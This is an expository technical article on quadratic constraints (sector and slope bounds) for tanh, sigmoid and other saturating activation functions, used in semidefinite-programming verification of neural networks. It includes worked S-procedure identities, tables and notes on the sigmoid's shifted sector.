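# Quadratic constraints for tanh, sigmoid and other saturating activation functions

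## How a quadratic inequality can stand in for an activation function

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed function to it, called the activation function. Saturating activation functions level off to a constant as the input goes to plus or minus infinity. The two best known are the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and the logistic sigmoid.

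A quadratic constraint is an inequality of degree at most two that every point on an activation function's graph satisfies. Researchers prove guarantees about networks by replacing each activation function with a few of these inequalities, which turns the search for a proof into a convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. Some points off the graph also satisfy the inequalities, so the replacement loses information, and how much depends on the choice of inequalities.

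### The verification problem

The verification problem is to decide whether a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a safe set S. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints*, give image classification as an example. X contains every image that differs from one correctly classified image by at most ε in each pixel, and S contains the outputs in which the correct class still has the highest score. They also consider a network used as a controller, where X is a set of states and the question is whether the controlled system, started anywhere in X, is still in X one step later.

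Testing inputs can reveal a violation but cannot prove that none exists, since X usually has infinitely many points. Computing the output set f(X) exactly is also very hard, because the set is not convex in general.

A feedforward network with m hidden layers computes

x₀ = x,  xₖ₊₁ = φ(Wₖxₖ + bₖ) for k = 0, …, m − 1,  f(x) = Wₘxₘ + bₘ.

The weight matrices W and bias vectors b are fixed numbers once training is over, and φ acts on each coordinate separately. For a single neuron, write v for the number that enters the activation function (the pre-activation) and w = φ(v) for the number that leaves it (the post-activation). The two saturating functions are

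tanh(v) = (eᵛ − e⁻ᵛ)/(eᵛ + e⁻ᵛ), with limits −1 and 1,

σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), the logistic sigmoid, with limits 0 and 1.

Tanh and the sigmoid σ both get close to their limits quickly, since tanh(3) is about 0.995 and σ(5) is about 0.993. At the origin, tanh is 0 and σ is 1/2.

### Inequalities in place of the curve

Everything in the network apart from w = φ(v) is linear, and linear relations are easy to handle. So the method replaces this equation with some inequalities that v and w satisfy because of it. It then looks for a proof that holds for all values satisfying those inequalities. The network's actual values satisfy them, so the proof also holds for the network.

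One inequality for tanh, taken as given for the moment, is w(v − w) ≥ 0. It holds because tanh(v) has the same sign as v and is never further from zero. The general form is

[v w 1] Q [v w 1]ᵀ ≥ 0,

where Q is a symmetric 3 × 3 matrix of fixed numbers. For w(v − w) ≥ 0 the matrix is this one, with rows and columns labelled by the entries they multiply:

| | v | w | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **v** | 0 | ½ | 0 |
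| **w** | ½ | −1 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last row and column are empty here, so this inequality does not use the constant 1 in the vector. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the usual definition in control theory leaves the constant out. Without it, the only available terms are v², vw and w². If a pair (v, w) satisfies an inequality built from those terms alone, so does (10v, 10w), because the left side is multiplied by 100 and keeps its sign. Treating small and large pairs alike in this way is awkward for a curve whose main feature is its behavior far from the origin.

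The constant entry allows linear and constant terms, which are needed to express the range of tanh as 1 − w² ≥ 0 and the range of the sigmoid as w(1 − w) ≥ 0. Biases also require the constant entry, because if v = ax + b, then w(v − w) contains the linear term bw.

Polynomial conditions can describe some activation functions exactly. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, v), is the only function that satisfies w(w − v) = 0, w ≥ 0 and w ≥ v together. No finite list of polynomial conditions describes tanh or the sigmoid exactly, because their formulas contain exponentials, so some loss is certain before any solver starts. *Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that ReLU and the clipped straight line have exact polynomial descriptions, whereas earlier work on tanh had to approximate its graph.

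### The S-procedure on one neuron

Take one tanh neuron and suppose v lies in [−1, 1], which is the same as 1 − v² ≥ 0. How large can w be? The S-procedure proves a quadratic inequality by writing it as a weighted sum of inequalities already in hand, with nonnegative weights, plus a remainder that is never negative. Here the following identity does it:

1 − w² = 2·w(v − w) + 1·(1 − v²) + (w − v)².

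Multiplying out the right side confirms the identity. The first two terms are nonnegative by assumption and the last is a square, so 1 − w² ≥ 0 and |w| ≤ 1. The weights 2 and 1 are the multipliers.

Nobody has to guess them. Let d be the bound to prove on w², and let τ₁ and τ₂ be the unknown multipliers. The remainder is

d − w² − τ₁w(v − w) − τ₂(1 − v²) = τ₂v² − τ₁vw + (τ₁ − 1)w² + (d − τ₂).

This is nonnegative for all v and w exactly when d ≥ τ₂, τ₂ ≥ 0, τ₁ ≥ 1 and 4τ₂(τ₁ − 1) ≥ τ₁². The smallest possible d is therefore the minimum of τ₁²/(4(τ₁ − 1)) over τ₁ > 1, which is 1. It occurs at τ₁ = 2, which gives τ₂ = 1 and the identity above.

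The true maximum of |w| is tanh(1), about 0.762, so the bound of 1 is correct but too large. A method is *sound* if everything it proves is true, and *conservative* if it fails to prove some things that are true. For example, the neuron satisfies |w| ≤ 0.9, but no choice of multipliers could prove this, because the pair v = 1, w = 1 satisfies both of the inequalities used, even though it lies well off the tanh curve.

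### From one neuron to a whole network

Now feed the output of this neuron into a second tanh neuron, so that w₁ = tanh(x) and w₂ = tanh(w₁), with x in [−1, 1]. The same kind of sum works again:

1 − w₂² = 2w₂(w₁ − w₂) + 2w₁(x − w₁) + (1 − x²) + (w₁ − w₂)² + (x − w₁)².

The resulting bound is |w₂| ≤ 1, but the true maximum is tanh(tanh(1)), about 0.642. Adding one layer widens the gap between the bound and the true maximum from 0.24 to 0.36.

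For a general network, Fazlyab and colleagues collect the input, all the post-activations and the constant 1 in one long vector z. Every pre-activation is a weighted sum of entries of z, so each neuron's constraint turns into a quadratic inequality in z. The input set gets the same treatment. If coordinate xᵢ ranges between lᵢ and uᵢ, then (xᵢ − lᵢ)(uᵢ − xᵢ) ≥ 0, and they give similar formulas for polytopes and ellipsoids. The safe set must also be quadratic, which covers the common case of a linear limit such as cᵀf(x) ≤ d. The whole proof then comes down to one matrix inequality,

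M_in + M_mid + M_out ⪯ 0,

meaning that the sum has no positive eigenvalue. M_in holds the input constraints with their multipliers, M_mid the activation constraints with theirs, and M_out the specification, with signs such that zᵀM_out z ≤ 0 means "safe".

For the proof, we multiply the matrix inequality by zᵀ on the left and z on the right, where z is any vector that occurs in the network. The first two terms are nonnegative because they are weighted sums of true inequalities. The total is at most zero, so the third term must also be at most zero, which is the specification. In the one-neuron example, the three terms are 1 − v², 2w(v − w) and w² − 1, which add up to −(w − v)².

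The matrices depend linearly on the multipliers, so finding the multipliers is a semidefinite program (SDP), a convex optimisation problem in which a matrix that depends linearly on the unknowns must have no negative eigenvalue. Here that matrix is minus the sum above. The solver can also treat the limit d as an unknown and minimise it, which gives the best bound that these constraints can prove. A safe set with several inequalities needs one SDP for each, so a classifier with ten classes needs nine, one for each wrong class.

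The number of unknowns grows linearly with the number of neurons if each neuron has its own multipliers, and quadratically if there are constraints for every pair of neurons. *SDP-CROWN* (2025), a paper on faster verification of ReLU networks, reports that semidefinite relaxations are typically tighter than most other convex relaxations, but that existing methods for solving them take roughly cubic time, which is too slow even for medium-sized models.

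Fazlyab and colleagues measured how tight the bounds were and how long they took to compute. They generated 100 random networks for each depth, with ten inputs and one output, let every input vary by 0.2 around 1, and computed upper bounds on the output. Mixed-integer programming gave the exact maximum but became too slow after two layers. Linear programming, a relaxation that takes less computation, gave the last bound.

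| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | SDP bound | Linear-programming bound | SDP time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.12 | 1.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 7.62 | 8.26 |
| 3 | – | 11.08 | 50.60 | 34.18 |
| 4 | – | 47.74 | 368.65 | 78.95 |
| 5 | – | 218.8 | 3004.9 | 164.63 |

The average SDP bound is about 5% above the exact value at one layer and 24% above it at two. For deeper networks there is no exact value to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the rise to 218.8 is real growth in the output and how much is looseness in the bound. The paper gives constraints for tanh, but all its experiments used ReLU, which has an exact quadratic description and no upper limit. The results show that the SDP can be much tighter than linear programming, but they are weak evidence about tanh networks.

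### When the solver finds no multipliers

If the search fails, the network may be unsafe, or it may be safe but the chosen inequalities cannot prove it. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2021), in *An Introduction to Neural Network Analysis via Semidefinite Programming*, distinguish complete methods, which either prove the specification or produce an input that violates it, from incomplete methods, which only compute an upper bound on the worst case. The SDP method is incomplete, so showing that a network is unsafe still requires finding an input that violates the specification.

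This method can fail to prove a true statement for two reasons. The constraints may admit points off the curve, as with v = 1, w = 1 above, or the S-procedure may miss a consequence that the constraints do imply. *A Survey of the S-Lemma* (Pólik and Terlaky, 2007) gives a small example of the second. Suppose s² ≥ 1, t² ≥ 1, s ≥ 0 and t ≥ 0. Then st ≥ 1, but no multipliers prove it. A proof would have to write st − 1 as a sum of the constraints, with nonnegative weights, plus a remainder that is never negative. Because st − 1 has no s² term, the constraint s² − 1 ≥ 0 must get weight zero and the remainder can have no s² term either. A quadratic that is never negative and has no s² term cannot have an st term, so neither the constraints nor the remainder can supply the st.

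The S-procedure is exact when there is a single constraint and some point satisfies it strictly. Yakubovich proved this result, the S-lemma, in 1971. A network with one neuron has two constraints, one for the input and one for the activation function, so the lemma does not guarantee exactness there. A fast and exact procedure for any number of constraints is unlikely to exist because, as Pólik and Terlaky note, general quadratic problems include integer programming. (For instance, the equation s² = s forces s to be 0 or 1.) In the one-neuron example, the whole gap between 0.762 and 1 came from the constraints and none from the S-procedure, so narrowing it requires better inequalities for tanh.

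### Origin in control theory

The technique is much older than its use on neural networks. Liberzon's 2002 survey, *Absolute Stability of Dynamical Systems (Survey)*, dates the theory to a 1944 paper by Lur'e and Postnikov on feedback systems of the form dy/dt = Ay + bφ(v), v = cᵀy, with φ(0) = 0. The linear part is known exactly, but φ is known only to satisfy 0 ≤ vφ(v) ≤ kv². The absolute-stability problem is to determine whether y returns to zero from every starting point for every such φ. With k = 1, the condition on φ is the inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0 used above. Aizerman conjectured in 1949 that it would be enough to check the straight lines φ(v) = hv, with h between 0 and k, but Pliss disproved this in 1956 with a third-order system. Counterexamples later disproved Kalman's 1957 version, which also restricted the slope of φ. The lasting results were sufficient conditions, above all Popov's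 1961 criterion, and Yakubovich's 1962 work on the matrix inequalities that arise in such problems. According to Derinkuyu and Pınar's review of the S-procedure, Lur'e and Postnikov used that procedure without theoretical justification, which Yakubovich and his students supplied in 1971. In 2019 Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas applied the method to network verification by treating the network as a discrete-time system, with the layer number as time and the same nonlinearity at every step. The two subjects have stayed close, and *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) applies its constraints both to an uncertain system with saturation and to neural networks.

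## Sector and slope bounds for tanh

The inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0 from the one-neuron example belongs to a family with two adjustable numbers, α and β, where α ≤ β. An activation function φ lies in the sector [α, β] if every point of its graph satisfies

(w − αv)(βv − w) ≥ 0, with w = φ(v).

For v ≠ 0, dividing the inequality by v² gives α ≤ w/v ≤ β, so the graph stays between the lines w = αv and w = βv. At v = 0 the inequality becomes −w² ≥ 0, which forces w = 0, so only functions with φ(0) = 0 can lie in a sector. Newton and Papachristodoulou (2022), in *Sparse Polynomial Optimisation for Neural Network Verification*, avoid this restriction by letting the two lines cross at (0, φ(0)). The two versions coincide for tanh because tanh(0) = 0.

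Multiplying out the product gives −αβv² + (α + β)vw − w² ≥ 0, which has this matrix:

| | v | w | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **v** | −αβ | (α + β)/2 | 0 |
| **w** | (α + β)/2 | −1 | 0 |
| **1** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0 and β = 1, it is again the matrix for w(v − w) ≥ 0. This inequality describes two wedges that meet at the origin, one for positive v and one for negative v. No linear inequality in v and w holds throughout both wedges, because their convex hull is the whole plane. A linear relaxation therefore cannot constrain v and w without some information about the range of v, while the quadratic inequality works for every v.

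### Slope restriction

A slope restriction compares two points on the same curve, (v, w) and (v′, w′). Write Δv = v − v′ and Δw = w − w′. Then φ has the slope restriction [α, β] if

(Δw − αΔv)(βΔv − Δw) ≥ 0

for every pair of points. Dividing by Δv² shows that every chord of the graph has a slope between α and β. *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* calls this an incremental sector condition, and in *Offset-free setpoint tracking using neural network controllers* (2020) the second point is the neuron's steady-state value.

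The matrix is the same as before, without the row and column for the constant, and it multiplies the vector (Δv, Δw). Written out for the four separate values, the slope restriction [0, 1] has this matrix:

| | v | v′ | w | w′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **v** | 0 | 0 | ½ | −½ |
| **v′** | 0 | 0 | −½ | ½ |
| **w** | ½ | −½ | −1 | 1 |
| **w′** | −½ | ½ | 1 | −1 |

Drummond, Turner and Duncan (2021), in *Reduced-Order Neural Network Synthesis with Robustness Guarantees*, define slope restriction using the derivative of φ rather than the slopes of its chords. The two definitions agree for differentiable functions, but the chord definition also covers ReLU, which is not differentiable at the origin.

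If Λ is the diagonal matrix of the neurons' multipliers, the weighted sum of the sector inequalities for a whole layer has the block matrix

[0 Λ; Λ −2Λ],

up to a factor of two, with the semicolon separating the two rows of blocks. The slope restriction uses the same blocks on differences. Sign conventions vary between papers. Pauli, Funcke and colleagues (2022), in *Neural network training under semidefinite constraints*, print the negative of this matrix and require the result to be at most zero.

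### Why both are [0, 1] for tanh

Since tanh v = sinh v / cosh v, the quotient rule gives

d/dv tanh v = (cosh² v − sinh² v)/cosh² v = 1 − tanh² v.

Tanh lies strictly between −1 and 1, so its derivative is greater than 0 and at most 1, and it equals 1 only at v = 0. By the mean value theorem, the slope of any chord equals the derivative at some point between its ends. Every chord therefore has a slope between 0 and 1, which is the slope restriction [0, 1].

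The sector bound follows from the slope bound when the second point is the origin. Since tanh(0) = 0, the chord from the origin to (v, tanh v) has slope tanh(v)/v, which also lies between 0 and 1.

Fazlyab and colleagues derive slope restrictions from a fact about convex functions. If the second derivative of a convex function stays between α and β, its first derivative has the slope restriction [α, β]. Tanh is the derivative of the convex function ln(cosh v), whose second derivative is 1 − tanh² v. They point out that all the common activation functions are gradients of convex functions, so the same argument applies to each.

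The ratio tanh(v)/v falls steadily as v moves away from the origin. For v > 0 its derivative has the same sign as 2v − sinh(2v), which is negative. The ratio and the derivative both tend to 0, but at very different speeds:

| v | tanh v | tanh(v)/v | Derivative at v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 (limit) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.462 | 0.924 | 0.786 |
| 1 | 0.762 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 2 | 0.964 | 0.482 | 0.071 |
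| 3 | 0.995 | 0.332 | 0.0099 |
| 5 | 0.9999 | 0.200 | 0.00018 |

For large positive v, the ratio tanh(v)/v is close to 1/v, while the derivative is close to 4e⁻²ᵛ. At v = 5 the curve is nearly flat, but the line from the origin to the curve still has a slope of about 0.2.

The sector [0, 1] cannot be narrowed if the inequality is to hold for all v. The ratio tanh(v)/v approaches 1 as v approaches 0, so any upper end β below 1 fails at a small enough v. For example, β = 0.99 fails at v = 0.1, where the ratio is about 0.997. For positive v, the ratio is less than 1/v, so any positive lower end α fails once v exceeds 1/α. For example, α = 0.01 fails at v = 101. The slope restriction cannot be narrowed either, because that would imply a narrower sector.

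These arguments allow v to take any value. If v stays in a bounded interval, the lower bound can be greater than 0. In *Stability Analysis using Quadratic Constraints for Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, Yin, Seiler and Arcak (2020) say that the global sector is often too coarse for stability analysis, and they use these local bounds throughout.

### A sector does not limit the slope

For functions with φ(0) = 0, slope restriction implies the sector condition with the same α and β, but the converse is false. For example, φ(v) = v·sin² v lies in the sector [0, 1], as tanh does, because φ(v)/v = sin² v is always between 0 and 1. Its graph oscillates between the line w = v and the horizontal axis. It falls from π/2 at v = π/2 to 0 at v = π, so the chord between these points has slope −1. Further out, the oscillations get taller but keep the same width, so the slopes are unbounded in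 both directions and no finite slope restriction holds.

A proof that uses only the sector must therefore cover v·sin² v as well as tanh. Adding the slope restriction excludes it.

Fazlyab and colleagues note that if φ has the slope restriction [α, β], then shifting its graph so that any chosen point lies at the origin gives a function in the sector [α, β]. For tanh, this means that the two wedges contain the whole curve when centred at any point on it. The sector condition is the special case with the centre fixed at (0, 0).

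### The neuron as an unknown gain

A pair (v, w) satisfies w(v − w) ≥ 0 exactly when w = kv for some gain k between 0 and 1. A proof based on the sector must therefore hold for every network in which each tanh is replaced by multiplication by such a gain. The gains may differ between neurons and change with the network's input. Drummond and colleagues attribute the method's conservatism to this generality, since the bounds it proves hold for all functions that satisfy the constraints.

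For two tanh neurons in a row, the sector allows both gains to be 1, so the output bound at x = 1 is 1. The true gains at this input are 0.762 and 0.843, whose product gives an output of 0.642.

In a feedback system, the gain may also change over time. The straight lines in Aizerman's conjecture correspond to constant gains, and a sector proof covers many more cases.

The loss can be much larger when a network relies on its neurons cancelling each other. Pauli, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *LipKernel*, use a network with two tanh neurons to approximate the cosine between −π/2 and π/2. After simplification it is

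f(x) = tanh(x + 1) − tanh(x − 1) − 0.5.

The function has a single peak of about 1.02 at x = 0 and levels off to −0.5 on both sides. Suppose x ranges over [−10, 10] and we use only the sector condition. At x = 10 the pre-activations are 11 and 9, so the condition allows any output of the form 11k₁ − 9k₂ − 0.5 with k₁ and k₂ in [0, 1]. Setting k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0 gives 10.5, and setting k₁ = 0 and k₂ = 1 gives −9.5. The true gains at this input are about 0.091 and 0.111, which make the first two terms nearly cancel. Because the sector condition lets the two gains vary independently, any upper bound derived from it alone must be at least 10.5.

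The slope restriction on the same network answers a different question much more successfully. The question is how far the output can move when the input moves, and the answer is the Lipschitz constant, the largest possible ratio of the change in output to the change in input. Let Δx be the change in x, and let Δw₁ and Δw₂ be the resulting changes in the two post-activations. The biases 1 and −1 drop out when two inputs are subtracted, so both neurons see the same change Δx. The following identity then holds:

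Δx² − (Δw₁ − Δw₂)² = 2Δw₁(Δx − Δw₁) + 2Δw₂(Δx − Δw₂) + (Δx − Δw₁ − Δw₂)².

The first two terms on the right are slope inequalities with multiplier 2, and the last is a square, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The steepest slope of f is about 0.93, so this bound is close to tight.

The usual quick method multiplies the norms of the weight matrices, which are √2 each here, and gives a bound of 2. That difference matters for training. Pauli and colleagues also fitted the cosine with a network of the same size whose weight matrices each had norm 1, so the quick method guarantees a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. That network outputs 0.76 at x = 0, where the cosine is 1, and 0.41 at x = π/2, where the cosine is 0.

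In this Lipschitz proof, the neurons again have independent gains, which now apply to differences, so that Δw₁ = s₁Δx and Δw₂ = s₂Δx with s₁ and s₂ between 0 and 1. Treating the gains as independent loosens the bound very little, because s₁ − s₂ always lies in [−1, 1]. How conservative a proof is therefore depends on the property being proved as well as on the constraints.

### Strictly inside the sector

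ReLU's exact description includes the equation w(w − v) = 0, which places its graph on the edges of the sector. The graph of tanh touches the edges only at the origin. For every other v, the ratio w/v lies strictly between 0 and 1, so w(v − w) is strictly positive. Fazlyab and colleagues say that good quadratic constraints are harder to derive for activation functions other than ReLU because their graphs do not lie on the boundary of any sector.

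Changing a multiplier only scales the whole inequality by a positive number, which leaves the set of pairs that satisfy it unchanged. Adding wider sectors, such as [−1, 2], excludes no further pairs.

The one-neuron proof shows what this slack costs. Its identity was

1 − w² = 2·w(v − w) + (1 − v²) + (w − v)².

At the worst input, v = 1, the left side is 0.420, the gap between the proven bound on w² and its true maximum. On the right, the sector term contributes 0.363, the input term 0 and the square 0.057, so slack in the sector accounts for 86% of the gap. The solver cannot remove this contribution by lowering the sector multiplier towards zero, because any proof in that example needs a multiplier above 1.

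Drummond and colleagues compare activation functions by listing six properties that have quadratic descriptions, and they expect more properties to give less conservative results in many cases. Tanh has three of them: a sector, a slope restriction and a bounded output. ReLU has all but the bounded output, so by that measure the solver has less information to use for smooth saturating functions than for ReLU.

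### Other saturating functions

Several other saturating functions have the same bounds as tanh. The last column gives the positive input at which each function reaches 90% of its upper limit.

| Function | Limits | Derivative | Sector and slope restriction | Input for 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tanh v | ±1 | 1 − tanh² v | [0, 1] | 1.47 |
| arctan v | ±π/2 | 1/(1 + v²) | [0, 1] | 6.31 |
| softsign, v/(1 + \|v\|) | ±1 | 1/(1 + \|v\|)² | [0, 1] | 9 |
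| v/√(1 + v²) | ±1 | (1 + v²)^(−3/2) | [0, 1] | 2.06 |
| erf v | ±1 | (2/√π)·exp(−v²) | [0, 2/√π], about [0, 1.128] | 1.16 |

Here erf is the error function, (2/√π) times the integral of exp(−t²) from 0 to v. Softsign needs an input about six times as large as tanh to get within 10% of its limit, but the two functions have identical sector and slope inequalities. A proof that uses only these inequalities for a tanh network therefore still holds when tanh is replaced by softsign, arctan or v/√(1 + v²).

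All five functions are odd, φ(−v) = −φ(v), and concave for v > 0. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses the same shape for tanh, convex to the left of the origin and concave to the right, to bound the curve above and below with straight lines. For v > 0, the derivative never increases because the function is concave, and it tends to 0 because the function levels off. It therefore lies between 0 and its value at the origin, φ′(0). Odd symmetry makes the derivative the same at v and −v, so the bound also holds for negative inputs, and it gives φ(0) = 0. The slope restriction and the sector are therefore both [0, φ′(0)], and neither interval can be narrowed. For positive a and c, the rescaled function c·tanh(av) has the bounds [0, ac].

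Levelling off alone does not guarantee this result. The function φ(v) = v³/(1 + |v|³) is odd, increasing and has limits ±1, but its derivative at 0 is 0 and it is convex for small positive v. Its largest ratio φ(v)/v is about 0.53, which gives the sector [0, 0.53], while its steepest slope is about 0.84, which gives the slope restriction [0, 0.84]. The two bounds therefore have to be computed separately. The logistic sigmoid is concave for positive v, as required, but it lies in no sector centred at the origin because its value there is 1/2.

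## The logistic sigmoid: slope at most 1/4 and a value of 1/2 at the origin

The logistic sigmoid has the same S shape as tanh, but it is less steep and equals 1/2 at the origin instead of 0. The smaller slope only changes a constant in the constraints, whereas the nonzero value at the origin makes the usual sector inequality false.

Differentiating σ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) gives

σ′(v) = e⁻ᵛ/(1 + e⁻ᵛ)² = σ(v)(1 − σ(v)),

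because 1 − σ(v) = e⁻ᵛ/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). For s between 0 and 1, the product s(1 − s) is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. The sigmoid takes the value 1/2 at v = 0, so its steepest slope is 1/4. Far from the origin the slope tends to 0 without reaching it. *Wolkowicz-Styan Upper Bound on the Hessian Eigenspectrum for Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026), a paper on the curvature of training losses, accordingly gives the derivative a maximum of 1/4 and an infimum of 0. By the mean value theorem, every chord of the graph has a slope between these two numbers, so the sigmoid has the slope restriction [0, 1/4]. Short chords near the origin have slopes close to 1/4 and chords far out have slopes close to 0, so no narrower range holds for all inputs.

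| v | σ(v) | Slope of the chord from (0, 1/2) | Derivative at v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 (limit) | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.231 | 0.197 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.190 | 0.105 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.121 | 0.018 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.083 | 0.0025 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.050 | 0.000045 |

The sigmoid's slopes at v = 2 and v = 4 are exactly a quarter of the tanh slopes at v = 1 and v = 2, respectively, for a reason given below.

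### Why a sector through the origin fails

At v = 0 the sector inequality reduces to −w² ≥ 0 for any α and β. The sigmoid has w = 1/2 there, which would require −1/4 ≥ 0, so no finite sector through the origin contains the sigmoid. The sector bound for tanh was derived from the slopes of chords starting at the origin, and that derivation applies only when the graph passes through the origin.

Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas respect this condition. In their list of activation functions, they give only a slope restriction for the sigmoid, but both a slope restriction and a sector for ReLU and two of its variants.

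It is an easy condition to overlook, because the same list gives tanh and the sigmoid the same slope range. Suppose someone enters the tanh inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0 for a sigmoid neuron. The identity

vw = w(v − w) + w²

then "proves" that vw ≥ 0, and therefore that σ(v) ≤ 0 for every negative v. The sigmoid is positive everywhere.

The same mistake can certify a false output bound. Let v range over [−0.1, 0.1]. The one-neuron proof for tanh, adapted to this interval, is

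0.01 − w² = 2w(v − w) + (0.01 − v²) + (w − v)²,

and it yields |w| ≤ 0.1. The true values of σ on this interval run from 0.475 to 0.525, so the bound is wrong at every single input. The algebra is correct and the multipliers are nonnegative. A solver checks nothing else, so it would return this unsound certificate without any warning.

Since w = σ(v) is positive, the false inequality w(v − w) ≥ 0 holds exactly when v ≥ σ(v), which is true for v above about 0.659. Testing only large positive inputs would therefore miss the error. At v = −1, 0 and 1, w(v − w) is −0.341, −0.25 and 0.197, so the inequality fails at the first two points.

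The sigmoid's value of 1/2 at the origin does not affect proofs about differences, because it cancels in σ(v) − σ(v′), just as Pauli and colleagues note that bias terms cancel in their condition for a Lipschitz bound. A Lipschitz proof that uses only the slope restriction is therefore sound for a sigmoid network without modification. The value at the origin matters when a proof concerns the outputs themselves, as in safety verification, or the distance of a controlled system from its equilibrium.

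### Moving 1/2 into the next bias

The chord argument works again if the chords start at (0, 1/2), which is on the sigmoid's graph. Their slopes lie between 0 and 1/4, so the shifted output u = w − 1/2 lies in an ordinary sector:

u(v/4 − u) ≥ 0.

This is the shifted-graph property of slope-restricted functions again, with (0, 1/2) as the point moved to the origin.

The next layer still expects w, so its bias has to absorb the difference. If that layer computes Ww + b, substituting w = u + 1/2 in every coordinate gives

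Ww + b = Wu + (b + r/2),

where r is the vector of row sums of W. Each neuron's bias increases by half the sum of its incoming weights. For example, a neuron with weights 3 and −1 and bias 0.2 computes 3w₁ − w₂ + 0.2, which equals 3u₁ − u₂ + 1.2. The network computes the same function as before, and only its internal bookkeeping has changed.

This version suits software that uses the older control-theory form of a quadratic constraint, which has no constant entry. Yin and colleagues do something similar in their stability analysis, where the proofs use the deviations v − v* and w − w* from each neuron's equilibrium values. They name tanh and ReLU, but not the sigmoid, as examples of the [0, 1] sector. A sigmoid neuron with v* = 0 has w* = 1/2, so w − w* equals u. If the equilibrium is elsewhere, the point where the two lines cross moves with it.

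### Putting the shift in the matrix

The alternative is to leave the network alone and write the shifted inequality in terms of w. With the sector lines crossing at (0, 1/2), the constraint that Newton and Papachristodoulou give for the sigmoid is

(w − 1/2)(v/4 + 1/2 − w) ≥ 0.

Multiplying out gives vw/4 − w² − v/8 + w − 1/4 ≥ 0. Each mixed term splits evenly between two symmetric entries of the matrix:

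| | v | w | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **v** | 0 | 1/8 | −1/16 |
| **w** | 1/8 | −1 | 1/2 |
| **1** | −1/16 | 1/2 | −1/4 |

The last row and column, which were zero for tanh, now contain the terms from the shift by 1/2. At v = 0 the inequality becomes −(w − 1/2)² ≥ 0, so w must equal 1/2, the sigmoid's value at the origin.

For a general function with φ(0) = λ and slopes in [α, β], the same expansion gives

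−αβv² + (α + β)vw − w² − (α + β)λv + 2λw − λ² ≥ 0.

Setting λ = 0 recovers the ordinary sector, so a program can use this one formula for tanh, ReLU and the sigmoid, provided it takes λ from the activation function rather than assuming it is zero.

Several relatives of the sigmoid need the same λ. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) groups activation functions that are the sum of a constant and an odd function. The sigmoid belongs to this group with the constant 1/2, since σ(−v) = 1 − σ(v), and so do two piecewise-linear approximations to it. The hard sigmoid rises from 0 at v = −3 to 1 at v = 3, so its slope is at most 1/6. The sparse sigmoid rises from 0 at v = −1 to 1 at v = 1, so its slope is at most 1/2. These slope bounds replace the sigmoid's β = 1/4 in the formula.

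The shifted inequality must replace the unshifted one. Including both "to be safe" is worse than leaving either out. At v = −1 the correct constraint requires w to lie between 1/4 and 1/2, while the false one requires it to lie between −1 and 0. No number satisfies both, and the S-procedure can turn the contradiction into a proof of anything. With v = −1,

−1/2 = 4(w − 1/2)(1/4 − w) + 3w(−1 − w) + 7w².

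The first product on the right is the correct constraint, the second is the false one, and the last term is a square. If both constraints held, all three terms would be nonnegative, which would imply −1/2 ≥ 0. Adding a large enough multiple of this identity to any attempted proof at v = −1 makes the proof succeed. A solver that minimises the output bound would then find no lowest value, which is a useful warning that some constraint is false.

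Even the correct constraint is loose far from the origin. At v = 4 it allows any w between 0.5 and 1.5, while the sigmoid's true value is 0.982. Newton and Papachristodoulou call this constraint very conservative and prefer two carefully placed sectors to one.

### Changing variables to tanh

Multiplying the top and bottom of tanh(v/2) by e^(−v/2) gives

tanh(v/2) = (1 − e⁻ᵛ)/(1 + e⁻ᵛ) = 2σ(v) − 1,

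and so σ(v) = 1/2 + tanh(v/2)/2. The sigmoid is therefore tanh with its input halved, its output halved and 1/2 added. Differentiating brings down a factor of 1/2 from the input, which combines with the 1/2 on the output to give the slope of 1/4.

If (v, w) is on the sigmoid's graph, then (v/2, 2w − 1) is on the graph of tanh. In matrix form, the vector (v, w, 1) becomes (v/2, 2w − 1, 1) when multiplied by

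| T | v | w | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tanh input** | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| **Tanh output** | 0 | 2 | −1 |
| **Constant** | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Any quadratic constraint for tanh with matrix Q therefore gives a constraint for the sigmoid with matrix TᵀQT. Applied to w(v − w) ≥ 0, it gives

(2w − 1)(v/2 − 2w + 1) = 4(w − 1/2)(v/4 − w + 1/2) ≥ 0,

which is the shifted sector again. Its matrix is four times the one above, and the solver's multiplier absorbs the factor of four. The same substitution turns the range of tanh, 1 − w² ≥ 0, into 4w(1 − w) ≥ 0, which is the range of the sigmoid.

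The matrix T is invertible, so quadratic constraints also translate from the sigmoid to tanh, and every constraint on one function corresponds to a constraint on the other.

An entire sigmoid network can be translated in the same way. Writing r for the row sums of W, as before, the rules are:

| Layer | Sigmoid network | Equivalent tanh network |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | W, b | W/2, b/2 |
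| Later hidden layers | W, b | W/4, b/2 + r/4 |
| Output layer | W, b | W/2, b + r/2 |

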